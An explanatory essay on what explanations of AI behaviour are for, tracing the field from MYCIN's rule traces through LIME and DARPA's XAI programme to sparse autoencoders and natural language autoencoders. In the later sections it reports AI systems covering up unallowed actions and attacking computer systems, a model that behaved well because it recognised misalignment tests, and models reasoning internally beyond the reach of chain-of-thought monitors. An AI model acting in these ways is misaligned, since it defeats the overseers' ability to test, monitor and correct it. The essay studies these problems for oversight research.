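# What explanations of AI behaviour are for: trust, debugging, testing and oversight

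## What counts as an explanation of an AI system's behaviour, and who needs one?

An explanation of an AI system's behaviour is an account of why or how the system produced it. The behaviour may be a prediction, a decision, a written answer or an action such as deleting a file. The account is usually for a person, but it can also be for another AI system that does the checking. Two overlapping research fields supply such accounts. Explainable AI (XAI) builds and tests methods for explaining AI systems, and interpretability studies how models work inside. Engineers want explanations to help them find faults, and testers want them to help judge whether a system is fit to release. Doctors and loan officers want a reason to follow or overrule a system's advice. Regulators and courts want to be able to trace responsibility when something goes wrong.

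These people want different things from an explanation. In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) imagine a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car's software interpreted its inputs. The passenger wants to know the purpose of the manoeuvre, which was to spare a life. A court wants to know which rules led to the decision, so it can decide who is responsible for the damage. Gilpin and colleagues call an explanation that suits one of these roles useless to the others. That seems too strong, since a court would probably want the developer's account in evidence. Still, the example shows why it is hard to call an explanation good without saying whom it is for and what it explains.

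### Why a model's builders have to ask

A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. During training, a program repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference. Nobody writes down the rule the model ends up following, so its developers can print every number in the finished model but have no description of what the numbers do together.

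Most current AI systems are neural networks, models that pass lists of numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. A language model turns the words of a request into such lists, transforms them layer by layer, and turns the result back into words. Researchers call the intermediate lists activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe them as rich in information about the model's computation but opaque to people as raw numbers. This is partly because there are so many numbers, and partly because a model need not divide up a problem as a person would. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, give the example of image classifiers that make mistakes when someone adds noise too faint for people to see, because the noise strongly affects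 the features the model has learnt.

Many language models also write out reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called the chain of thought, is sometimes a way around the problem, but a model can also do part of its reasoning in its activations without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the reasoning into its chain of thought.

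### The kinds of explanation

Researchers call an explanation local if it covers a single output and global if it covers the whole model. A refused loan applicant wants a local explanation, while a regulator deciding whether to approve the bank's model wants a global one. Anyone can read both kinds directly from a short formula or a small decision tree. For larger models, developers mostly use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, note the irony of using a second complex algorithm to address the opacity of the first.

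*Feature attribution* scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. Some methods alter or mask parts of the input and measure how the output changes. LIME, a widely used example, makes many small changes to one input and fits a simple model to the results, which approximates the complex model near that input. Other methods calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in each part of the input. For an image, this produces a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that affected the output most.

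McDermid and colleagues show that attribution can reveal differences between models that accuracy scores miss. They trained two neural networks on records of 1,839 intensive-care admissions to predict whether a patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. One was a convolutional network and the other a plainer deep network, and they were about equally accurate, at 86.5% and 87.1%. An attribution method showed that the convolutional network gave age, gender and ethnicity almost no weight and relied more on things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. The plainer network gave more weight to age and gender. McDermid and colleagues caution that a model that ignores such characteristics can still be biased. A regulator could use the attributions to ask better questions, but answering them would take further work.

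A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In a hospital, for example, it might describe the change in a patient's condition that would allow discharge. The change should be as small as possible, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure its size. Related methods explain an output by showing similar cases or the training examples that most influenced the model.

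*Accounts of internal mechanism* describe what happens between a system's input and its output. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), Preece, Harborne and colleagues saw no prospect of getting readable traces of reasoning from a neural network's activation patterns. By 2026 Anthropic had a tool that comes closer than they expected, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). It is a pair of models, one that turns an activation into a passage of text and another that tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation resembles the original. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, and the text drawn from its activations named "rabbit" as the coming rhyme before the model had written it. The texts can also be wrong, and sometimes contain details that were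 nowhere in the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not directly reward accurate explanations. Accuracy has to arise as a by-product of rewarding text from which the activation can be rebuilt.

*The model's own words* are the easiest kind of explanation to obtain, because a user can ask a language model why it gave an answer or read its chain of thought. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, defends such self-explanations by arguing that a technically correct account may be too hard for its reader to act on, whereas a language model can adjust its wording and detail to the person asking. But a self-explanation is not guaranteed to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what caused the behaviour.

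### One refused loan, explained twice

An invented example shows how two of these kinds can both be correct and still point an applicant in different directions. A bank scores applicants with a formula:

score = 0.5 × income in thousands − 2 × missed payments

It approves anyone who scores 10 or more. An applicant with an income of 24 and three missed payments scores 12 − 6 = 6, and the bank refuses the loan.

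A feature attribution compares the applicant with a baseline. Take the average applicant, who has an income of 30 and one missed payment and so scores 15 − 2 = 13. The refused applicant scores 7 points less. Income contributes 0.5 × (24 − 30) = −3 to the difference and missed payments contribute −2 × (3 − 1) = −4, so by this comparison the missed payments lowered the score more.

A counterfactual explanation shows what would bring the applicant's score up to the cut-off of 10, which is 4 points away. An income of 32 would raise the score to 10 (16 − 6 = 10), and so would one missed payment instead of three (12 − 2 = 10).

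The attribution shows why the applicant scored lower than average, while the counterfactual shows what would have got them the loan. Either can change without the other. If the bank raises its cut-off to 12, the shares stay at −3 and −4, but the applicant now needs an income of 36 or a clean payment record. If an analyst instead compares the applicant with a typical refused one, who has an income of 20 and three missed payments, income adds 2 points and missed payments contribute nothing, but the changes needed for approval stay the same. An applicant who took the original attribution as advice could still be refused, because raising their income to the average of 30 removes the whole −3 but only brings the score to 9.

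Attribution is harder to calculate for real models. In this formula the inputs do not interact, so each input's share is the same regardless of the order in which the average values are replaced with the applicant's. When inputs do interact, the order matters, so many methods use Shapley values from game theory. These treat the inputs as players who earned a payout together, and average each player's contribution over all the orders in which they could have joined. The computation needed for an exact answer grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so tools such as SHAP approximate it. Martens and colleagues warn that two runs of an approximate method on the same case can produce different lists of important features.

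Neither explanation shows whether the refusal was fair. Martens and colleagues distinguish why a system denied someone credit from why that person is a bad credit risk. A model can predict well from inputs that do not cause anyone to default. McDermid and colleagues add that XAI methods describe how a prediction came about without giving good reasons for it. The people who chose the training data and approved the formula have to explain why a missed payment should take two points off an applicant's score.

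### Who asks, at which stage and for what

Researchers have drawn up several lists of the people who need explanations, and the lists differ mainly in what they sort by.

Preece and colleagues divide the people who want explanations into four communities according to motive. Developers want to test and debug, theorists want to understand neural networks, and users must decide whether to act on an output. Ethicists, a broad group that includes lawyers, journalists and politicians, want assurance of fairness and accountability. They borrow a distinction from software engineering between verification (did we build the system right?) and validation (did we build the right system?). They suggest that developers and theorists care more about verification and so prefer explanations that draw on the model's inner workings, while users and ethicists care more about validation and find post-hoc explanations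 useful. They admit that this risks overgeneralising, and the division fits current practice poorly. Anthropic, for example, has used NLAs to audit new models before release, and such audits examine a model's internals to answer a validation question, whether its behaviour is acceptable.

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, sort people by their relation to the system into users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. This finer division matters because it separates people who want different things. Preece and colleagues mention an insurance company with an AI tool for pricing policies, and count the staff who operate the tool, the company's director and its clients all as users. For Langer and colleagues, the director is a deployer, who wants the staff to accept the tool and the tool to comply with the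 law, while a client is an affected party, who wants fair treatment. Langer and colleagues collected 29 such wants from more than 100 publications, most of which claim that explanations would satisfy the want but offer no evidence that they do.

Roles themselves are the target of Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*. They object that a role bundles what a person knows with what that person needs. An auditor may want the same fine detail as a developer without the same training, and a doctor and a patient may both be "consumers" of a diagnosis who need quite different accounts of it. Their own scheme, which they checked against 58 papers, describes knowledge separately and then sets out needs on three levels. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding and trust, which they do not expect any tool to deliver directly. Below these come seven objectives:

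- to debug or improve a model
- to comply with standards or regulations
- to work out how to act on an output
- to justify an action that the output influenced
- to understand how a system uses one's data
- to learn about a subject
- to contest a decision

The bottom level consists of five concrete tasks, each of which can serve several objectives. For example, checking whether a single prediction is reliable helps both a doctor deciding on treatment and a lawyer challenging a decision.

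This is the most useful of the three schemes for judging whether explanations work, because it names jobs at which an explanation can succeed or fail. Martens and colleagues offer a shorter list of five purposes: to win acceptance for a system, to justify individual decisions, to reveal wrong reasoning so that someone can correct it, to improve the model and its training, and to help everyone involved learn. The lists overlap a good deal. The main difference is that Martens and colleagues count acceptance as a purpose in its own right, which causes problems.

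Timing also matters. McDermid and colleagues distinguish explanations given before, alongside and after a prediction. A regulator approving a system needs a global account in advance, a clinician needs a local one at the bedside, and an accident investigator or someone challenging a decision needs one afterwards. The table lists typical questions for three groups: developers, who build and train a system; testers, who examine it before release; and overseers, who watch, audit or regulate it.

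| | Training | Testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Which training data produced this behaviour? | What caused this failure, and what would remove it? | Why did the system go wrong in this case? |
| **Tester** | Which bad habits might training have taught? | Did the model pass for the right reason? | Does it work in use as it did in the tests? |
| **Overseer** | What data and design choices went into it? | Is the evidence good enough for approval? | What caused this harm, and who answers for it? |

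An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English queries in other languages, and NLAs helped Anthropic's researchers find the training data responsible. In deployment, according to Lindsey, demand for explanations increasingly comes from incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions that their instructions did not allow. Investigators want to know what was going on inside the model when it acted.

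Incidents like these involve agents, which are systems that plan, keep a memory and use software tools over many steps. The older idea of an explanation is harder to apply to them. The loan formula has two inputs and one output, but with an agent, what needs explaining may be a goal, a plan, a stored memory or the result of a tool call forty steps earlier. Raza, Radwan and colleagues find in *Transparency in Agentic AI* that methods designed for single predictions work poorly for agents, with large gaps in their coverage of tool use, memory and groups of agents working together.

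Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a standard that would apply in every cell of the table. They call findings about a model actionable when they inform a decision that someone would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal beyond interpretability research itself. They ask researchers to name the audience and the decision in advance. The standard is demanding, and they do not want to impose it on exploratory work, but it seems about right for explanations offered as a means to safety or accountability.

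### Do people want explanations?

Most of these lists come from reading papers, but for *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems. The interviews averaged 23 minutes. Only about half of the professionals said they always wanted explanations, or even that they needed better ones. The interviewers had expected everyone to say so.

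The rest of the interviews help explain this. Several participants did not want to know how a system worked as long as they could rely on it or on the engineer who built it. Many wanted to know what data a system had been trained on, whether that data matched the situation they faced, and how the system fails. They liked to "poke around" by changing an input to see what happened, and they preferred talking to a developer to reading a prepared text. They also asked how a system worked in general more often than why it had made a particular decision, whereas most XAI tools explain particular decisions. Five complained that the explanations they received were always too shallow or too detailed.

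Participants' roles did not predict these wishes well. All but two participants had worked in more than one role, and people in different roles sometimes wanted the same thing explained in the same way, which supports Suresh and colleagues against those who sort people by role. But the sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through professional contacts. The participants were highly educated and many could phone an engineer, whereas a refused loan applicant usually can't and has more reason to want a written explanation.

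### Where the purposes conflict

People who want explanations can want incompatible ones. A developer who suspects a fault in a loan model wants the weights, the comparison point and a few hundred similar cases, while a manager who has to sign the model off wants a two-sentence explanation. Martens and colleagues observe that the detail a developer needs may overwhelm an ordinary user, while a version simple enough for that user may not satisfy a regulator, who expects formal and complete documentation.

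Whoever shortens an explanation chooses what to leave out, and may benefit from the omission. Martens and colleagues describe a bank that tells a rejected applicant she would have been approved with a combination of a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller loan. This explanation is true, but it omits the fact a regulator would most want to know, which is that she would also have been approved if she were a man.

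Openness also has disadvantages. Telling an applicant that an income of 32 would have been enough reveals something about the bank's threshold, which the bank may regard as a trade secret. Langer and colleagues raise a similar worry that explaining a low score on a personnel test might help candidates game it. How much this matters depends on what the explanation leads people to change. The bank wants applicants to start paying their bills on time, but a personnel test becomes less informative when candidates learn which phrases score well.

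Acceptance and correction are harder to reconcile. A deployer wants staff to use the system, and a reassuring explanation helps. But an explanation that reveals wrong reasoning should lead staff to reject the output, and one that reassures them in every case cannot do this. People are also easy to reassure. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 finding by the psychologist Ellen Langer that people will accept empty information if it has the grammatical form of an explanation, and they warn of systems that become trusted without being trustworthy. A bank and its customers both have reason to want appropriate reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

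Giving different readers different explanations eases the conflict over detail. Hoffman and colleagues describe an IBM demonstration that explains loan decisions through separate interfaces for the customer, the loan officer and the data scientist. The explanations range from similar cases to broad views of the underlying data. Tailoring does little to resolve the conflict over acceptance, because the parties disagree about what the explanation should lead people to do.

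## How did explaining AI systems become a research aim?

Explanation entered AI research in the early 1970s, partly as a way of finding bugs. A group at Stanford University was building MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them with. MYCIN was an expert system, meaning its knowledge consisted of if-then rules that programmers wrote with specialists' help. To help with debugging, Edward Shortliffe, one of its creators, added a command that displayed, in the programming language LISP, the rule behind whatever question the program was asking. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the group's later book about the project, the team realised at its weekly meetings that the same display would be useful to doctors if it were in English. Researchers have since found other purposes for explanations.

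### Replaying the rules

MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could conclude something about the organism's identity. It then checked whether the conditions of those rules were met, which could mean trying further rules or asking the doctor a question. It stored every goal and rule it tried in a tree. Randall Davis, who joined the project soon after it began, used this tree to add two commands. WHY moved up the tree from a question to the goal it served, and HOW moved down from a conclusion to the rules and facts behind it.

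*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces a MYCIN session in which a doctor types WHY in response to a question about whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The program prints that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and lists what it has already established about the organism's staining, shape and use of oxygen. It then prints the rest of rule 37: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. When the doctor types WHY again, the output shows that the category matters for identifying the organism. When the doctor types HOW about the use of oxygen, the program prints the number of the rule it used, rule 27. For the staining result, it prints "You said so" and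 the number of the question the doctor answered.

These explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful, because the program printed the same rules that it ran. Companies later copied the approach in nearly every commercial tool for building expert systems.

Looking back, the team gave five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Doctors are morally and legally responsible for how they use a program's advice, so they have to understand it and may need persuading to follow it. But an explanation that persuades a doctor to follow bad advice does harm, and the list does not distinguish this from persuading a doctor to follow good advice.

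Doctors did want explanations, or expected to want them. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible demands on a computer adviser from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions came first, at 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45, and becoming the standard for acceptable practice came last, at −0.80. The physicians seem to have wanted advice they could question and overrule.

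The sample probably leaned towards enthusiasts. Of the 146 respondents, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the other 61 had replied to a mailing with a 41% response rate. Almost half had no experience with computers, so many were rating a kind of tool they had never used. The survey is good evidence of what doctors would ask for, but it did not test whether explanations would improve their decisions. The MYCIN team nevertheless took it as confirmation that explanation was the most important requirement for an acceptable system.

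### Why a rule trace does not justify a conclusion

When William Clancey built GUIDON, a tutoring program that used MYCIN's rules to train medical students, he was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations helped them. One rule in Clancey (1983), *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, prohibits prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. MYCIN could show that it had applied this rule, but it could not explain that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Nobody had put that reason into the program, which could prescribe correctly without it. A student who doesn't know the reason cannot judge when an infection is dangerous enough to risk stained teeth.

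The order of MYCIN's questions was even harder to justify. To determine what kind of meningitis a patient had, the program tried the relevant rules in numerical order, which was the order in which the programmers had entered them. So the true answer to "why did you consider this possibility first?" was often a rule number rather than a medical reason.

Clancey proposed adding three kinds of knowledge. *Support* would give the causal reason for a rule, *structure* would classify findings and diseases, for instance into common and unusual causes, and *strategy* would set out a plan for working through them. He did not assume that experts could readily state all of this. Physicians who followed a rule often could not explain why it was correct, or took so long to give a reason that they were clearly not reporting a conscious step.

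William Swartout came to a similar conclusion from a program that advised on digitalis, a heart drug. He argued in 1983 that a program's code records what to do but leaves out the knowledge its programmer used to decide on it. His own system, XPLAIN, generated the advice program from a model of the medical facts and a set of general principles, and kept a record of each step. It could then justify its advice by tracing it back to those facts, because Swartout had first written them down in a form the system could use. The problem he and Clancey described also applies to a bank's lending model. Even a more faithful trace of why the model refused a loan would not explain why the applicant is a bad risk.

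### Explaining what a machine has learnt

Questioning specialists and writing down their rules was slow, and machine learning offered a way to get rules from examples instead. Ryszard Michalski, a pioneer of the field, wanted it to produce knowledge that people could use. His comprehensibility postulate, published in 1983, required its results to be symbolic descriptions similar in meaning and structure to those a human expert might produce from the same cases. A person should be able to grasp each component of a description as a single piece of information and put it into ordinary language. Michalski treated the readable description as the product itself, not as an addition to it like the explanations MYCIN gave with its advice.

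Neural networks, which became popular again in the late 1980s, did not meet this standard. During the 1990s researchers tried to meet it by extracting rules from networks after training. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, who surveyed these methods in 1995, hoped that the rules would let engineers use networks in safety-critical systems and help scientists find patterns in data. Some methods examined each unit in a network to find the combinations of inputs that switched it on. Others relied only on the network's answers. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik's TREPAN, for example, had the network classify many inputs, including artificial ones, and grew a decision tree to reproduce its answers.

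These researchers needed to measure how well the rules matched the network, so they used fidelity, the share of new cases on which the two give the same answer. Accuracy could not measure this, because two models can be similarly accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose a network is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and an extracted tree is right on 88. If they make their mistakes on different cases, they disagree on 22 of the 100, so the tree is a poor guide to the network despite predicting almost as well. Even perfect fidelity shows only that the tree gives the same answers, since the network could reach them in a different way.

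### Explanations as grounds for trust

In 2012 a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The network had about 60 million adjustable numbers and worked directly on pixels, so a set of rules extracted from it would have been too long to read and would have described the brightness of individual pixels. Researchers turned to explaining single outputs, first with saliency maps and then with LIME. "Why Should I Trust You?" (2016) presented LIME as a way for people to decide whether to trust a prediction.

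In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton pointed out that researchers called models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant or why anyone should want the property. Some meant that a person could work through the whole model by hand, others that each of its parts made intuitive sense, and others only that a separate method could produce a helpful picture or sentence afterwards. A model can have one of these properties without the others. A linear model that uses thousands of heavily processed inputs can be harder to follow than a small neural network that uses raw ones, even though people usually count linear models as interpretable.

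Papers also gave varied purposes for explanations, and many promised trust. Lipton argued that if trust means confidence that a model will be accurate, demonstrating its accuracy should be enough, without an explanation. If researchers meant something else, such as confidence that the model makes mistakes only where a person would too, he thought they should say so. He treated transferring a model to new conditions as a separate purpose. This is probably the best reason to want more than an accuracy score, because a model can score well in one hospital by relying on something that is absent from the next. Lipton also warned that people may end up choosing post-hoc explanations that are convincing but misleading.

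In response to the same confusion, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim (2017) proposed ways to test explanations, and Cynthia Rudin (2019) argued that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to understand without a separate explanation.

### The DARPA programme

In 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced the programme that gave XAI its name. DARPA wanted machine-learning methods that produced more explainable models while keeping their accuracy high, and it wanted users to be able to understand, appropriately trust and manage the resulting systems. The intended users were intelligence analysts, who must decide which of a system's findings to follow up, and operators of autonomous vehicles, who must decide when to let a vehicle act alone.

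The work ran from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and another team, which included Clancey, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory organised the evaluation. The builders had to test their systems by comparing users who saw explanations with users who saw only the outputs. They measured how satisfied users were, how well they understood the system, how well they did the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should. This was an advance on the 1981 survey, which could only ask doctors what they wanted.

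In a 2021 retrospective on the programme, David Gunning, who had started it, and three colleagues reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that gave only decisions, which is much what the physicians had said forty years earlier. Explanations improved users' performance when the task was hard enough for users to need them, but the effort of interpreting an explanation could also make users do worse. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and in unusual cases. Different users needed different explanations.

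The programme also left a public toolkit of methods and a large research community. It had set out to help users trust AI systems appropriately, but it could report only a set of conditions under which explanations sometimes help.

### The attempt to reverse-engineer networks

DARPA's teams mostly wanted to help people use AI systems. A smaller group, first at Google and OpenAI and later at Anthropic, wanted to understand the network itself, and this work became known as mechanistic interpretability. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, pseudonym, 2026) revisits a 2021 statement of its aims by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. If it succeeded, researchers might be able to explain the safety problems of current language models, find new ones, and perhaps anticipate those of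 future models. No earlier group had expected so much from explanations. MYCIN's users, for example, had wanted only the reasons for a particular piece of advice.

Researchers started with individual neurons, the units of a network that each output one number. Some neurons responded to one recognisable thing, but others were *polysemantic*, meaning they responded to things with no obvious connection. The most famous example responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many patterns.

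Suppose an activation has only two numbers but has to represent three topics, and the model gives each topic its own direction: (1, 0) for dogs, (−0.5, 0.87) for cars and (−0.5, −0.87) for taxes. A text that is strongly about cars might produce the activation (−1, 1.74), which is twice the direction for cars. It is hard to tell the topic from the first number alone, because all three topics affect it.

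*Sparse autoencoders* are small neural networks that researchers train to recover such directions. The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers, f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Vf + c. In the basic version, training adjusts W, b, V and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises large values in f, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers fix the lengths of the directions in V, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making f smaller and V larger. In the invented example, a well-trained autoencoder would turn (−1, 1.74) into roughly (0, 2, 0), with one entry for each topic. Researchers call each entry a feature, and name it by looking at the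 texts that make it large. In 2024 Anthropic used the method on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers increased the feature's value, the model's answers shifted towards the bridge.

The examples were impressive, but the reconstructions lost a lot of information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a language model's predictions become when it continues from a reconstructed activation instead of the original. Replacing the activation at a single layer usually made the predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The exact figure depends on an extrapolation that is hard to get right, but an explanation that leaves out this much could easily leave out what an overseer is looking for.

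### DeepMind's negative results

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the team, says that in the first half of the year it tried to improve scores for how well autoencoders rebuilt activations, and he thinks it learnt little from this. Later the team began asking what the technique could do.

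The team published its answer in March 2025, in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The main test was to detect harmful intent in users' requests from a language model's activations. The team compared sparse autoencoder features with a simpler method, a *linear probe*, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in an activation and adds up the weighted numbers to get a score. The researchers expected the features to do better on unfamiliar kinds of request, because a probe might rely on accidental cues in its training examples, while a clean feature for harmful intent should still work.

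Instead, linear probes on the raw activations were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. The best single feature could not fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar requests, but was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes trained on activations rebuilt by the autoencoder also did worse on unfamiliar requests than probes trained on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the information about harmful intent. After these results, the team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

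The results are narrower than the title suggests. Nanda's own summary is that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting what might be going on when researchers don't know what to look for, but do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. An investigator may well need such suggestions, but they have to be checked, because a convincing description is easy to get. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collect evidence that several methods, including sparse autoencoders, produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learnt nothing. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard statistical methods found signs of a response.

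### Two laboratories change their priorities

In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it could test. Nanda's favourite example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had behaved perfectly in tests for misalignment, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers took the model's activations for a prompt about being in a test, subtracted those for a prompt about talking to a real user, and then subtracted the resulting difference from the model's activations during the evaluation. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluation as a test. Nanda thought the work was valuable even though it involved no reverse-engineering.

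Nanda gives several reasons for the change. Models have become capable enough to show the behaviours that worry safety researchers, so researchers can now study those behaviours directly. Researchers also fool themselves easily, so they need an objective task to test whether an insight is true, and a well-chosen one to test whether it is useful. The team still explores out of curiosity, but aims to check after two weeks whether the work has led to such a task. It tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its chain of thought, and develops new ones only when those fail.

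The purpose of explanations also narrowed. Researchers once hoped to understand a model completely enough to rule out deception. Nanda now wants to explain particular incidents. If a model puts a security hole into important monitoring code, for instance, its developers need to know whether it was confused or meant to do harm, and they need evidence strong enough to convince others. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reported that Nanda considered the most ambitious version of the field probably dead because he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

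Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. He says it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was turning out to be practical enough to support monitors that Anthropic already uses.

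Lindsey's other reasons are more about urgency. Overseers have relied on reading what models write, which may stop working as models do more of their reasoning internally. OpenAI, for example, has found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which its models misbehaved and predict how training will shape the next ones. So Anthropic's team changed course largely because other people in the company needed answers, whereas DeepMind's did so mainly because it distrusted its old measures of progress.

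### The case for continuing

One objection to the new approach is that it may filter out the most important work. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is almost impossible to say in advance how a major breakthrough will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting the effects of their theories before inventing them. This is a fair warning against expecting every project to produce useful results quickly. It helps less in choosing between ambitious projects, because when researchers cannot say what such a project is for, it usually does not lead to a major breakthrough.

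Some researchers think the ambitious programme failed because it started from a mistake. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to seemingly unrelated things. He helped find the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, and now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. In his view, most of these neurons started with one function that gradually broadened. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain the original letters. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, he estimates that roughly 90% of cases had one main function and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7%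 of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly, without a second network to untangle them.

His colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tested this on a related model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of what each neuron does. From a description alone, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based on its description, they recovered 73% of the performance that could be restored. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

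These results are much better than most of the field expected, but they are less decisive than they look. The 95% comes from distinguishing passages that activate a neuron from random text, which is easier than distinguishing them from similar passages. Bushnaq's warning about autoencoders, that a small rise in prediction error can hide a large loss of ability, also applies here. Explaining why a model decided to attack a computer system is also much harder than describing neurons one at a time, because the decision may involve thousands of them over many steps.

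testingthewaters admires the work but notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether it applies to their unpublished designs. The same writer stresses that people wanted to reverse-engineer language models in the first place because the models do unexpected things in unexpected situations. A description that predicts a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text may fail in exactly those situations, so Goodfire's descriptions need testing on inputs that look nothing like the text behind them.

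## How is the quality of an explanation judged?

Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire judged their neuron descriptions by whether another model could use them to predict when a neuron would respond. Other researchers ask whether an explanation reads well, whether it helps a doctor make better decisions, or whether experiments on the model support it. These tests measure different things. A faithful explanation reflects what caused the behaviour, an understandable one gives readers a better idea of how the system behaves, and a useful one helps them do a particular task better, such as catching wrongly refused loans. A printout of a network's numbers is faithful but unreadable, and an explanation that a loan officer easily understands can still be false.

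An explanation can be useful even if it is unfaithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a tool that is supposed to highlight the words behind each of a text classifier's outputs. It highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works, but users find the words more convincing than the punctuation, so they accept more of the right outputs and reject more of the wrong ones.

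Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to keep faithfulness apart from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to its reader. Readers can judge plausibility from the explanation alone, but to judge faithfulness they would need to know how the model works, and then they would not need the explanation. For example, if an explanation of a refused loan cites the applicant's shoe size, the model may use shoe size or the explanation method may be broken. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a survey of the tests that researchers use, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) warn that looking at explanations cannot show whether the model or the method is at fault.

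### Three levels of evaluation

Most researchers classify evaluations of explanations by who takes part and how realistic the task is, a scheme from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017).

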